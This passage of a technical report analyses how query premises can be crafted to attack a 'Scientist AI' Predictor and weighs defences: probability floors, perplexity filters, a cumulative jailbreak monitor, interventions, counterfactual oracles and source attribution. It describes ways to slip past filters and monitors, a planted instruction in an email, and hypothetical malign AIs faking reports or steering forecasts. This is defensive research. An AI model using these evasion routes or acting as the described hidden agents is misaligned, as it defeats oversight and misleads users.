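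But this only partly answers the worry about dangerous plans. Better data and more training generally help against a false hidden-agent hypothesis, but they make this danger worse. As the Predictor becomes more accurate, the guarantee of honesty gets stronger, and the Predictor also gets better at judging which plans work.

The word "misuse" also covers only some cases. It fits a manager who wants to forge records, but not a charity director who supposes that donations doubled by December and asks what the charity did. If misleading letters to elderly donors are rare but very effective, they will get a good deal of weight in the answer, just as forgery did. The director had no bad intentions and built no agent. A careful director would notice the problem with the letters, but might not notice a similar problem in a plan with forty technical steps.

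A question that assumes an impressive paper was written isn't misuse either, and it needs no scaffold. One such question, asked in good faith, is enough to make the model give weight to the possibility that a malign author wrote the paper. Asking whether the paper's advice is sound would expose much of the danger, but the user has to think to ask.

Bengio told Wiblin that he was working on an agent with the same kind of guarantee as the Predictor, made by training the Predictor further in a modified way. This would answer part of the objection, since people who want an agent would have a safer one, but it would not stop anyone from writing the loop themselves. The July 2026 version of the formal paper doesn't include this work, so outsiders can't yet check whether the guarantee carries over.

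## Impossible, improbable and unfamiliar premises, and the rule of refusing them

Most of the attacks in the last two sections depend on an unlikely premise. For example, the user supposes that the data supplier has been lying for years, or that ten suspicious facts about one manager are all true. One possible defence is to refuse premises that are too unlikely. Bengio and colleagues proposed a rule of this kind in 2025, partly because a question asked under an impossible premise has no correct answer, even when nobody is attacking the model.

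### Premises that cannot be true

A conditional probability is a ratio:

P_n(y | x) = P_n(x and y) / P_n(x)

Suppose the premise is that the till was short on Friday and was not short on Friday. Its probability is zero, and so is the probability of this premise combined with anything else, so the ratio is 0/0. Rewriting the formula as a product shows how this affects training:

P_n(x and y) = P_n(y | x) × P_n(x)

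If P_n(x) is zero, the equation holds whether P_n(y | x) is 0.05, 0.95 or any other number. Every answer therefore satisfies the training objective equally well.

When a query's premise is impossible, every answer is equally valid. Bengio and colleagues relate this to the principle of logic that anything follows from a contradiction. They worry that it leaves room for hidden influence. If a goal-directed process had formed inside the network, it could pick the answers that push events toward its goal without any penalty. They therefore want every query to have exactly one valid answer.

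This worry assumes that a goal-directed process already exists, which the rest of the design tries to prevent. Without one, the answer would depend on accidents, such as how the network generalises from similar premises. But an attacker can exploit these accidents by writing many contradictory premises and keeping the one that gives the most useful answer. The guardrail might not help, because the context for its harm estimate typically includes the user's premise, which would make the estimate just as arbitrary.

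A premise can also be impossible because it conflicts with the training data. If the data contain a direct measurement that the till was short on a certain Friday, the premise that it balanced that day has a probability of zero. Most records, though, are communication acts, and their content may be false. A user can suppose that a newspaper's report was wrong, since newspapers make mistakes, but not that the newspaper never printed it.

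In their 2026 formal paper, Bengio and colleagues note that the posterior has a unique value whenever the premise and the training data together have a prior probability above zero. They also require a training objective whose only optimal solution is the posterior, across a fixed family of queries. This requirement can be met only if the family contains no impossible premises, so someone has to exclude them.

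Impossible premises may be difficult to keep out. Bengio and colleagues expect a premise to be a list of clauses joined by "and", where each clause can offer alternatives. Deciding whether such a list can be true is a notoriously hard problem for computers. For example, a user could describe a staff rota with forty conditions that look ordinary individually but that no rota can satisfy together. The network also can't rule a premise out entirely, because its outputs always lie strictly between zero and one. At best, it gives a contradiction a very small probability. In practice, the check for impossible premises is a check for very improbable ones, and a well-hidden contradiction might pass it.

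### What a floor guarantees

Under the 2025 rule, the system rejects contradictory premises. If a premise's probability falls below a small threshold, the system can reject it, especially if harm could result, or pass the query to a person. Bengio and colleagues don't give a value for this threshold, which this report calls the floor.

One reason given for the floor is numerical instability. Suppose the network's estimates of joint probabilities can be wrong by one in a billion. Dividing by P_n(x) magnifies this error. If the premise has a probability of one in a thousand, the answer can be wrong by one in a million, which hardly matters. If the premise has a probability of one in a billion, the answer can be wrong by as much as one.

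The floor also limits how far a premise can raise a hidden-agent hypothesis A. "A and x" can't be more probable than A alone, so

P_n(A | x) = P_n(A and x) / P_n(x) ≤ P_n(A) / P_n(x)

Suppose A has a weight of 2^−40, about one in a trillion, and the system refuses every premise with a probability below 2^−20, about one in a million. Then no accepted premise can raise A's weight above 2^−40 / 2^−20 = 2^−20. By the averaging formula, A can't shift any answer by more than that.

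The bound holds however cleverly the attacker words the premise and however many queries they try. A language model has no such bound, according to the theorem of Wolf and colleagues, because a long enough prompt always works. Carrying earlier answers forward doesn't get around the floor either, since each addition makes the premise less probable. In the previous section, a user built a ten-step plan by adding each chosen step to the premise. The assumed goal had a probability of 0.00279, which uses up 8.5 of the 20 bits, and each step with a probability of one quarter uses up two more. The system would refuse the question about the seventh step, unless the user could sum up the earlier steps in fewer or more probable clauses.

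How much the floor helps depends on A's starting weight. The table gives the highest weight that A can reach under an accepted premise.

| Starting weight of A | Floor of 2^−10 | Floor of 2^−20 | Floor of 2^−30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2^−10 | no limit | no limit | no limit |
| 2^−30 | one in a million | one in a thousand | no limit |
| 2^−40 | one in a billion | one in a million | one in a thousand |

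The top row shows the shop manager who invents figures, and none of these floors protects against him. To keep his weight below 1%, the system would have to refuse every premise with a probability below about 10%, which would make it nearly useless.

A also has to stand for all hidden-agent hypotheses together, because an attacker can use any of them. If their combined weight were more than one in a million, as Christiano thought plausible for the universal prior, a floor of 2^−20 would set no limit. A's starting weight matters little without a floor, but once there is one, each halving of that weight also halves the ceiling, which makes the prior's penalty on hidden agents much more useful.

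The bound uses the posterior probability of the premise, but the system has only the network's estimate. If the network estimates 2^−19 for a premise whose posterior probability is 2^−30, the system accepts it, and A's weight could reach one in a thousand. Such mistakes are hard to find by testing. Only about one premise in a million should turn out true at this level, so a tester would need many millions of cases to notice a discrepancy.

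A user might also avoid the check by leaving the premise empty. They could ask for the probability of "x and y", then for the probability of x, and divide the first answer by the second to get P_n(y | x). This requires long questions, though, and Bengio and colleagues expect questions to be short. The system could also report any very small answer only as "below one in a million", which would make the division useless.

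### What a floor costs

Suppose an honest shop owner describes her shop in thirty ordinary details, such as the make of the till, the day of the delivery and which of four assistants opens up on Mondays. If the details are independent and each has probability 1/4, the premise has probability (1/4)^30, or 2^−60. A rule that refuses any premise with probability below 2^−20 would refuse this one, even though it contains nothing suspicious. If the details are equally likely with or without a hidden agent, A's weight stays at 2^−40.

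Ten such details bring a premise down to the floor, and an eleventh takes it below. A doctor describing a patient or an engineer describing a fault would run into the same problem. This would affect ordinary use, because the designers want premises that join many clauses. The rule treats specific premises as dangerous, but almost any full description of a real situation is very improbable in advance. The same is true of the training data, whose prior probability must be far lower than 2^−60.

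The system could apply the floor to the user's own clauses and leave out the statements the Explainer adds. That is probably necessary, but it doesn't help the shop owner.

Alternatively, the floor could scale with the length of the premise, for example by allowing two bits per clause. The owner's thirty details would then pass. But so would an attacker's twenty statements that are certain if A is true and have a probability of one quarter otherwise, and these raise A's weight from 2^−40 to one half. More statements of this kind would pass and raise it further, so this rule sets no ceiling on A's weight.

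### Perplexity filters

Developers have tried something very similar with language models. A perplexity filter measures how improbable a text is, word by word, under a language model's predictions, and rejects the text if the average is too extreme. For a text of n words,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log P(word | the words before it))

If every word had a probability of one in fifty, the perplexity would be 50. Real filters use tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Dividing by n has the same effect as an allowance per clause, so a long ordinary text scores no worse than a short one.

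The early filters targeted near-gibberish strings that an optimisation program adds to a request. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) reports that a filter caught every prompt containing such a string, but also flagged about one in ten ordinary prompts. According to *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024), a perplexity filter perfectly separated such strings from natural prompts until the researchers adapted the strings to it.

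*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes Google's tests with text planted in emails. A perplexity threshold worked extremely well against unreadable strings but not against readable attacks. According to the report, one threshold also may not suit every topic.

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested fluent jailbreak prompts more directly. They collected 100 prompts from more than 40 public sources, including role-play and persona prompts, and tried six defences on six open models. The perplexity filter flagged none of 3,000 records. This is partly by definition, because they count a prompt as a fluent jailbreak only if its perplexity is in the ordinary range. But the prompts were already public, and nobody had tuned them to the defences being tested.

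The odds formula explains why a filter would miss such text. In the seven-line example, each line is three times as likely to come from the hostile character, so the seven lines supply about 11 bits of evidence. If each line has twenty words and the text has an ordinary perplexity of 50, the lines carry about 790 bits of surprise. Normal variation between texts can easily hide a difference of 11 bits.

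A probability floor should work better for a world model than for a language model. A world model's probability for a premise depends on the facts stated, so paraphrasing makes no difference if the network understands both versions. A claim that receipts are missing might add two or three bits of improbability in a world model, while the sentence expressing it might add a hundred in a language model. The evidence for A is therefore a much larger part of the total in a world model, though the shop owner's thirty details show that it can still be hard to pick out.

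### Refusing on the weight of the agent

It would be more precise to refuse a premise because it raises A's weight, however probable the premise is. By Bayes' rule, the increase is

P_n(A | x) / P_n(A) = P_n(x | A) / P_n(x)

The owner's details are as likely with A as without it, so the likelihood ratio is one. The table below compares a floor of 2^−20 with a rule that refuses any premise under which A's weight would exceed one in 100,000. A's initial weight is 2^−40. A "pointed" statement has a probability of one if A is true and one quarter otherwise.

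| Premise | Probability of the premise | Weight of A given the premise | Floor | Limit on A's weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thirty ordinary details | 2^−60 | one in a trillion | refuse | accept |
| Ten pointed statements | 2^−20 | one in a million | accept | accept |
| Twenty pointed statements | 2^−39 | one half | refuse | refuse |
| A itself | 2^−40 | one | refuse | refuse |

The two rules differ only on the harmless premise, where limiting A's weight gives the better result. But the system can apply this limit only if it can recognise A. Someone has to write A down as a statement, perhaps that an agent has shaped the training data to serve its own goals, and an attacker will look for a hypothesis that the statement doesn't cover. A list of suspect causal models wouldn't work in the 2026 version, because its query language can't refer to particular models.

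The rule can also be worded too broadly. A fraud investigator who asks about forged till records has to raise the weight the model gives to a scheming manager, so a rule against doing this would block a proper use of the system. Limiting the rule to world-level agents would allow the investigator's query, but it would also allow attacks that concern one manager. Those attacks distort only the answers about one shop.

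Another difficulty is that the attacker chooses the premise under which the network estimates P_n(A | x). A premise that confuses the network about the question may also confuse it about A.

The Explainer could also be used to look for A. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues expect an explanation involving an agent to appear among the Explainer's statements, provided the network can express it in words. The system could sample explanations for the premise and check them for agents. If it sampled explanations in proportion to their weight, 100 samples would have a 63% chance of including A at least once when A's weight is 1%, but only about a 10% chance when it is 0.1%. That may be good enough for most questions, but not for questions about rare disasters.

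Pratap and colleagues also tested a chatbot defence that adds up evidence in much the same way. After each turn of a conversation, a monitor estimates how many times more likely that turn is in a harmful conversation than in a harmless one. It adds the logarithm of this ratio to a running total, which can't fall below zero, and stops the conversation once the total passes a limit. In theory, this is the best available method if harmful turns raise the total on average and harmless ones lower it, but it caught only about 12% of the successful jailbreaks. When an attacker splits a goal across several turns, each turn can look harmless, so the total never rises.

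Pratap and colleagues built this monitor from a more general published design, so a better scorer might have caught more. A world model also has an advantage here, because it receives the whole premise at once and an accurate posterior accounts for how the clauses combine. Still, the monitor's method of adding up evidence was sound, and it failed because it didn't detect the evidence.

The limit on A's weight is clearly better if people can give a good description of the hypotheses they are worried about. The floor works without a description, as long as the total weight of the bad hypotheses is small enough. It seems sensible to use the floor to choose premises for a closer look, and to refuse only those that then seem to favour A. The 2025 paper's option of passing a query to a person would fit this, although a busy service would receive too many long, innocent premises for people to read.

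### Premises the network has not learned to handle

The danger described so far comes from what the posterior implies, but the Predictor may also be wrong about a premise when the posterior is right.

The 2026 paper gives a result about confident mistakes, the worst type. For a small number ρ, say 0.02, a query counts as a failure if the Predictor answers above 99% when the posterior is below 98%, or below 1% when the posterior is above 2%. With enough training, the share of such queries, weighted by how likely users are to send each one, becomes arbitrarily small (Proposition 4.14).

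The proof first shows that in any failure, the Predictor and the posterior differ by more than ρ/2, which is one percentage point here. Bengio and colleagues have already assumed that, for any fixed error size, the share of queries with a larger error shrinks to zero as training continues, so the share of failures must also shrink to zero. The proposition therefore depends on that assumption, and it still allows the rare overconfident answers mentioned in the first section. Bengio and colleagues compare such an answer to a well-established scientific theory that fails when an experiment reaches untested conditions.

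Suppose one query in a million produces a confident error. Someone who asks a thousand questions has a 0.1% chance of getting one. An attacker whose program sends ten million queries should find about ten, even if the program picks queries at random from those users normally send. A program that uses each answer to choose the next query would probably need far fewer.

Attackers study the finished network and choose queries that exploit its errors, so we can't account for them by counting their queries among those that users are likely to send. That would treat the mix of queries as fixed while training continues. If more training removes the errors attackers were using, they will move on to the ones that are left.

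A guarantee for the worst query would be much stronger. Elsewhere in the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that the error on each query shrinks to zero as training resources grow. Queries have a maximum length and a finite vocabulary, so there are finitely many of them, and with unlimited training this result would eventually cover the worst one too. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and premises of up to 1,000 tokens, there are about 10^4,699 possible premises. No training run could check more than a tiny fraction of them, so the error on the worst query depends almost entirely on how well the network generalises.

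The floor might also help with unfamiliar premises. The 2025 plan trains the network partly on examples generated from the world model, and a one-in-a-million situation should appear in about one in a million of them. Refusing rarer premises would keep users closer to the situations the network was trained on. The protection is incomplete, because training can deliberately include rare situations and because a probable premise can still be unfamiliar. For example, a long combination of "and" and "not" that is almost certainly true would pass any floor, but the network might never have been trained on anything like it. A perplexity filter seems better suited to this problem than to persona text, since it was built to catch inputs with an unusual form. As with language models, an attacker could adapt the input to the filter.

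Bengio and colleagues distinguish between training that gets the details of a theory slightly wrong and training that misses a good theory altogether. They compare the search for theories to looking for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. In the till example from the first section, if training had missed the possibility of a faulty note counter, the network would attribute everything to the thief and put the probability of another shortfall at 0.60 instead of 0.50. An attacker could look for cases like this, where training missed the innocent explanation.

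For missing theories, they suggest giving the system every existing human theory as a candidate. This should work well for tills and less well for things people don't yet understand. For errors of detail, they suggest estimating a range around each probability and being more cautious when the range is wide. If the estimated probability of harm is 1% but could be as high as 10%, the system can act on the higher figure. But the estimated range may also be wrong on a strange query, so an attacker would look for a query where the network is wrong and the range is narrow.

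### Reasoning for longer before answering

The 2025 paper's other defence is to spend more computation on difficult queries. Bengio and colleagues compare a network's immediate answer to human intuition, which is fast but often incoherent and easy for an advertiser or a demagogue to manipulate. They suggest adding a slower stage that searches for short explanations, arguments or proofs to reduce the uncertainty about the query.

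Suppose a tangled premise leads the network to estimate a 0.5% chance that the owner will lose money. The slower stage proposes several sets of intermediate statements, for example that the manager alone can change the record or that the owner never compares it with the bank deposits. Averaging over these sets gives 8%. Such a large gap is a reason to trust neither estimate and to refuse the query. Alternatively, the system could immediately correct the network by using these sets as training examples. Bengio and colleagues compare this to adversarial training, in which developers train a network on known attacks, but here the training would happen during the attack.

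This makes an attack harder, because the premise now has to produce a consistent set of wrong numbers instead of just one. How much harder depends on whether the errors are independent. If they are, averaging over many sets of statements cancels most of them out. But every estimate uses the attacker's premise, so the errors may all be in the same direction. The 2026 paper argues that the training objective penalises a chain of estimates that looks plausible at each step but reaches a harmful conclusion. That should make such chains rare, but an attacker can still search for one.

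The nearest evidence that this defence would work is an experiment by Filbry and colleagues, in which reasoning brought some language models close to exact Bayesian answers. It suggests that extra computation can fix ordinary errors of inference, but the problems were not chosen to make the models fail.

More reasoning also can't help if the premise really favours A, because it moves the answer closer to the posterior. Under the twenty pointed statements, the posterior gives A a weight of one half. A thorough network would find the connection between the statements that a quick and careless one might miss. The defence works against the network's mistakes, so a system that uses it would still need the floor or a limit on A's weight.

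If the system corrects the network while answering a query and then discards the correction, the next attacker finds the same weakness. If it keeps the correction, the Predictor is no longer stateless, because one user's query changes the answers that later users receive. An attacker could then send queries to influence the corrections. It might be safer to discard the correction but record the query, so that developers can examine it before training the next version.

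## Replacing observation with intervention, and limiting what a query may mention

The defences in the last section let the premise count as evidence and then limit the damage. The designers could instead change the query so that its premise doesn't count as evidence, or restrict what the query may mention.

### Finding the lawn wet and wetting it

Suppose it rains on 30% of nights, and the lawn is wet on 90% of mornings after rain and on 10% of other mornings, perhaps because of a sprinkler. Someone who finds the lawn wet should raise their probability of rain from 30% to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or 79%. If they instead wet the lawn with a hose, their probability of rain should stay at 30%.

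In causal modelling, do(x) means that someone sets x by hand, so x gives no evidence about its usual causes. When the shop owner finds the camera footage missing, the weight of the theft hypothesis rises from 0.2 to 0.8. If she deletes the footage herself, the weight stays at 0.2, and the probability of a shortfall next Friday stays at 0.20 unless the deletion tempts someone to steal.

The same is true of whole causal models. Suppose x has a single cause, c. When a user observes x, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each model W by the probability that W gave to x:

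P_n(W | x) ∝ P_n(W) × Σ_c P_n(c | W) × P_n(x | c, W)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Setting x replaces the model's rule for x with the instruction that x is true, so the last factor becomes one:

P_n(W | do(x)) ∝ P_n(W) × Σ_c P_n(c | W) × 1 = P_n(W)

The premise doesn't change the models' relative weights, however long or suspicious it is. A world-level model with a hidden agent and a weight of 2^−40 keeps that weight and can't shift the answer by more than 2^−40.

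The 2026 design already includes a limited version of this. Bengio and colleagues require the Predictor to answer queries in which do() sets one of the system's own released predictions. Such a clause may change the probabilities of future variables but not of past ones, which they take to include the causal models and everything that could have caused the training data. Applying the rule to whatever a user puts in a premise would extend the design and require more theory, since their formal query language doesn't yet contain do().

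The protection is uneven for agents in a single case. The table uses the earlier example of the manager who may be inventing till records (A), with starting odds of 1:1,024.

| Premise | Weight of A if observed | Weight of A if set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten suspicious records | 50% | 0.1% |
| Four incriminating traits | 50% | 1.5% |
| The manager invents the figures | 100% | 100% |

Under intervention, listing records, the equivalent of a many-shot prompt, stops working if the records are all effects of what the manager did. Describing him still works in part, because some traits are causes. Being sacked over false accounts is mostly a sign of dishonesty, so setting it adds little. But debts, a quarrel with the cashier and sole access to the record might push a man towards fraud. The table uses assumed factors of 2, 4 and 2 for these three, which together multiply the odds by 16, compared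 with 1,024 when all four traits are observed.

Asserting that an agent exists works just as well under intervention, because a user can set the statement "the manager cheats" to true. Wording matters for the same reason, since "the receipts are gone" sets only a fact about some paper, while "somebody has secretly burned the receipts" also introduces an agent.

### The price of setting everything

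A doctor who reports a patient's fever wants to know what caused it. If the system treats the fever as set, the report is no more informative about the cause than if somebody had warmed the patient with a blanket. Similarly, if an owner asks who took the money after the footage disappeared, and the system treats the disappearance as set, she gets the same answer as before it disappeared.

Scientific inference also needs observation, and experiments combine it with intervention. A researcher sets the dose and observes the result, and only the result is evidence about which theory is right. A system that treated the result as set, like the dose, could not learn from it. In Bengio and colleagues' 2025 plan for choosing experiments, the system samples a theory, then samples an outcome assuming that the theory is correct and someone performs the experiment. It can then estimate how much it would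 learn from the experiment.

Questions about decisions lose much less. "What happens to sales if we close on Mondays?" is naturally a question about setting a variable, but so is "What happens if I forge the records?" When a user sets the cashier's departure, the probability of forgery stays at 0.1%, because an outcome set by hand is not evidence of the plan behind it. But the user can still set each plan in turn and ask how probable the departure is. Setting forgery still gives a probability of 0.9, so intervention removes only one of the two ways of planning.

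When a user sets a variable instead of observing it, the answer also depends on the direction of causation. The two causal models of an object's mass fit every observation equally well, but they disagree if a user sets the kilograms. The model in which kilograms determine pounds changes the pounds, and the other doesn't. If the two models are equally probable, the answer is a meaningless average. This is easy to fix for pounds and kilograms, but the same ambiguity arises wherever the data don't settle the direction of causation, and an attacker could look for such cases.

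Intervention also avoids most of the undefined conditional probabilities described in the last section, because a setting has a well-defined result even if the event would almost never happen by itself. Undefined probabilities return if the settings contradict each other.

A useful system would therefore need both kinds of premise. One possible mix is to treat a user's own hypotheticals as set and to accept observations only from records that the operators have checked. That would suit a hospital with its own instruments better than a public service. Another is to let observations change what the system believes about the case at hand, while keeping the weights of the causal models fixed at their values after training:

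answer = Σ_W P_n(W) × P_n(y | x, W)

This differs from the ordinary average only in using P_n(W) instead of P_n(W | x). Ten suspicious records would still raise the probability of a scheming manager to one half, as a fraud investigator would want, but twenty pointed statements about a world-level agent would leave its probability at 2^−40. The drawbacks are that a user couldn't learn from a premise which general theory is right, and answers to related questions would no longer exactly obey the laws of probability.

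This works only if the dangerous agent is part of the causal model itself. In a model where suppliers sometimes lie, whether a data supplier has a secret plan could be an open question, and then the fixed weights wouldn't protect against it. Freezing every possible cause of the training data would cover the supplier, but also the manager, whose conduct caused the till records. Somebody would have to choose by hand which causes to freeze.

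### Oracles whose answers nobody reads

A released answer can cause trouble because people act on it. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a fall in a share price, which makes investors sell, so the price falls. An optimistic forecast might also have come true. If several answers would each be right once released, something has to choose between them, and a system with goals could use that choice to steer events.

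*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a design that removes the reward for steering. An oracle is an AI that can act only by answering questions. As a worst case, the paper assumes that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that some answer would persuade its operators to release it.

1. People ask for a number F, such as a company's share price in three months, and the oracle writes down an answer o.
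2. With a small probability, an erasure happens.
3. If there is no erasure, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits until F is known and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.

The reward is therefore

R = I_E × S(F, o)

where I_E is one if an erasure happens and zero otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, meaning a score that is highest on average for someone who reports the true expected value. Minus the squared error, −(F − o)², is one. The oracle does best by answering with the expected value of F given an erasure. A manipulative answer gains it nothing, because the reward comes only in cases where no one sees the answer.

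One test of the idea used a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, company number i made 26 − i. If people saw it, the profit was 70% of that figure plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from cases where the forecast was erased before anyone saw it, and its error in those cases fell to zero. Its error did not fall to zero when people saw the forecast, because it was still predicting the profit the company would make if nobody saw it. For example, a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 once people had read the forecast of 6. For that company, the only forecast that would have come true if people saw it was 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

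The design gives up some accuracy to remove the incentive, which is what people want for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (see below for a variant) points out that a good prediction of a risk should help prevent it, and a forecast of what would happen without the warning does that.

The variant in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) moves the erasures into the world model the oracle uses for planning, so real users never lose an answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the original design as two copies of the world, one where people read the answer and one where they don't. The reward depends only on the copy where nobody reads the answer, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the other.

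Armstrong and O'Rourke point out limits of their design. The automatic system must be able to check the answer, so asking whether a treatment works is useful only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. The operators also mustn't ask a second oracle the same question when the first answer is erased. The first oracle could anticipate this, and would then predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer.

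Their other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, limits the answer instead, so the oracle picks from a list that people consider safe, such as "yes" and "no". Its reward must depend on the current answer alone, or the oracle could spread a harmful message over several harmless replies. Two oracles that each supply five bits can together pick out one of 1,024 messages, so the operators should check and reward the first answer before asking for the second. The Predictor's single number is also a low-bandwidth answer, but a user who builds a plan from forty such numbers, as in the loop described earlier, gets around the limit without collusion.

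### Putting the erasure in the premise

The Scientist AI has no reward to withhold, so Bengio and colleagues specify the erasure in the query. A user asks for the probability of an event assuming that the system's output has no influence, for example because someone deletes it at once. A second instance of the system can then judge whether showing the answer to people would cause harm, without changing the answer.

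They require the imagined scenario to be consistent with the training data, since otherwise any answer would be valid. A scenario that is consistent with the data but improbable is also a problem, because it is evidence for whatever could have caused it. Suppose the records show that operators nearly always read the answers, an ordinary mishap that leaves an answer unread has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and a secret takeover after which nobody reads the answers has a probability of 1 in a million. The premise that nobody reads the answer then raises the probability of a takeover to about 1%, roughly ten thousand times what it was. Hubinger and colleagues worry about this because people rarely ignore a powerful predictor.

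To fix this, they suggest that the operators commit in advance to ignoring the output if a quantum random number generator gives a certain result, and that the query suppose it did. An unread answer is then equally likely with or without a hidden AI, so it isn't evidence for one. They doubt that this fully works, because the predictor might treat the result as a sign of tampering with the generator, and other predictors might forecast the missing answer and influence people that way. Overall, they are pessimistic about conditioning on an unread answer.

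Intervening to erase the answer avoids the first of these doubts. In the 2026 version, the system can release a value that means "no prediction", and the guardrail already compares the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it. A query could use do() to set the output to that value, and the missing answer would then give no evidence about why it was missing.

Either way, erasure closes none of the three routes by itself. If the premise states that a manager is scheming, describes him as such or lists his suspicious records, the model gives him the same weight whether or not anyone reads the forecast. Erasure only stops the forecast from influencing him, for example by leading him to copy a predicted shortfall into the record as cover.

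### Keeping the Predictor out of the query

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues also suggested leaving any reference to the AI out of the query. This is meant to guard against a hidden agent inside the trained network, which is different from an agent in one of its hypotheses. Since the Predictor is stateless, such an agent could learn about its situation only from the text of the query. Without that knowledge, it couldn't tell an important query from a trivial one, or save its dishonest answers for when they would help it. When a reference is unavoidable, they suggest stating in the premise that the AI is disconnected from its surroundings.

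The ban also helps somewhat against hidden-agent hypotheses. It blocks the outright claim that someone falsified the Predictor's training data, because that claim mentions the Predictor. It does not block claims about a manager and a till, which have no connection with the Predictor.

Describing and listing are harder to block. A premise might mention a system that keeps no memory, returns a number between zero and one, and stopped receiving data in a certain month. A few such facts could identify the Predictor, just as the harmless details together identified one man, and a filter that looks for its name would pass them all. The form of the query might also reveal the Predictor, since few people outside such a system write long lists of clauses joined by "and".

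A query can also refer to its own answer indirectly. The 2026 query language builds statements about released predictions in stages, so a statement can explicitly mention only queries from an earlier stage, never its own answer. But the statement "The number on the office screen at noon is above one half" mentions no query at all. If the screen shows the Predictor's answer to that very question, an answer near one makes the statement true and an answer near zero makes it false, so either answer is right once released. Hubinger and colleagues describe this problem more generally, noting that a model that believes it is predicting its own output can output almost anything and be correct, so nobody can guarantee what it will do.

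The 2026 paper deals with this by treating the released number as something set, separate from the Predictor's estimate. For each candidate number q, the system asks how probable the statement would be if it released q, and looks for a value that agrees with the result:

q = Q(y | x, do(released answer = q))

For the office screen there are two such values, and for other questions there may be none. The surrounding code must choose, using explicit criteria that people can audit. This seems better than leaving the choice to the network, but it requires the Predictor to reason about its own released answers, which the 2025 advice was meant to avoid. The guardrail needs the same ability, because it must estimate what an answer will do once people see it. A compromise would be to keep the ban for users and exempt the guardrail's own queries. The network would still learn during training that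 its answers have effects, so the ban would withhold less information from a hidden agent.

### Supposing a world without a powerful AI author

When asked about an impressive future paper, the predictor may predict one written by an AI. Hubinger and colleagues propose adding conditions that make an AI author unlikely. The premise might be that a disaster has destroyed the chip factories, that computing has become much more expensive, or even that a nuclear war has set civilisation back but left enough safety researchers alive to continue their work. These events need not be desirable, but the predictor must assign them a reasonable probability and predict that they would be likely to slow AI down.

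They think this method can reduce the risk only so far, because a condition on the future can't remove an AI that already exists in secret. The condition can even make that AI more likely. Suppose the predictor assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to a secret malign AI existing today and 30% to someone building one within ten years. Conditioning on reports that an earthquake has destroyed the chip factories cuts the second figure to 1%. Suppose also that such an earthquake has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and that a secret AI would certainly fake the reports. The probability of a secret AI then rises from 0.01% to about 9%, but the total risk still falls from 30% to roughly 10%. If the earthquake were ten times less likely, the probability of a secret AI would be about one half, and the condition would increase the total risk.

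The user also may not know which case applies, because that depends on the predictor's probabilities. For example, the predictor may have calculated that a particular war is far less likely than people think.

If a system accepted interventions as well as observations such as news reports, a query could set the factories as destroyed. The probability of the secret AI would then stay at 0.01%, because there would be no reports to explain, and the total risk would be about 1% in both versions of the example. This may be the best use of do() against hidden authors, provided the network has learned what setting a variable means.

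Hubinger and colleagues' other remedies come with doubts of a similar kind:

- Train only on older data and predict no later than the present. This moves the floor back to a time when a secret AI was less likely, but it wastes recent data. Asking a model trained on data up to 2022 about a nuclear war in 2020 contradicts what it knows, and it might conclude that the past was faked or that the text is fiction.
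- Suppose that the developers used a safer method of building AI. The user must already know of such a method, and could then simply build the AI. They think this is more useful as a backstop.
- Remove AI-written text from the training data, so that the model learns never to predict it. A few missed documents could spoil the lesson, and a malign AI could persuade people to write what it wants.
- Accept only answers that a computer can check as proofs. Few useful answers take that form, and a person who reads the proof may still be exposed to whatever else it contains.
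- Ask for no more than the model can deliver. Users could try a series of increasingly improbable premises and stop when the answers no longer improve, because anything beyond that adds risk without adding quality.

These remedies depend on the user wanting a safe answer. An attacker would leave the conditions out, so the operators would have to attach them to every query, much like the fixed instructions developers place before a chatbot's text. If a condition makes a malign AI a hundred times less likely, a user who describes one or lists its traces has to supply 6.6 more bits of evidence, or about seven more statements that each double the odds. A user who asserts that such an AI exists doesn't have to outweigh the condition. But the assertion makes the combined premise less probable, so a minimum probability for premises is more likely to catch it.

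## Attributing query text to its source and screening the answers

A premise in a query also affects the answer less if the system treats it as a user's claim rather than as a fact. The Scientist AI treats most of its training data as claims that people made, and its designers could have it treat queries the same way. If the answer is still misleading, the guardrail may withhold it.

### Turning an instruction into a record

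Bengio and colleagues allow two kinds of training record. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone ran, or a proven statement. Everything else is a communication act, a record that a named source said something at a certain time and place. Lu and Bengio (2026) give an example in *AI Safety*: when a company says its product is safe, the system records that the company said so on that date. The Predictor uses all the evidence to assess separately whether the product is safe.

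The system applies the same labelling to documents it fetches while working on a query. Suppose a supplier's email about the till contains an instruction for any AI reading it to blame the cashier. A language model receives that instruction in the same stream of text as its user's request, and may follow it. The Scientist AI converts the email into a statement that the supplier sent those words on 3 June. The Predictor can only return a probability for the question, so the instruction affects the answer only as evidence.

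Such a line is still evidence, though. If it is a hundred times as likely when somebody is framing the cashier, it adds 6.6 bits to that hypothesis. This raises the hypothesis from odds of 1:1,024 to a probability of about 9%, and the cashier looks less guilty. An attacker who expects this could plant a clumsy order in the manager's name to make the Predictor suspect the manager.

### Attributing the premise to the user

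The user's own premise can contain both factual statements and communication acts, and the Predictor treats all of them as true. Given "The receipts are gone," it treats the receipts as gone, but given "a user reports that the receipts are gone," it treats as true only that the user reported it.

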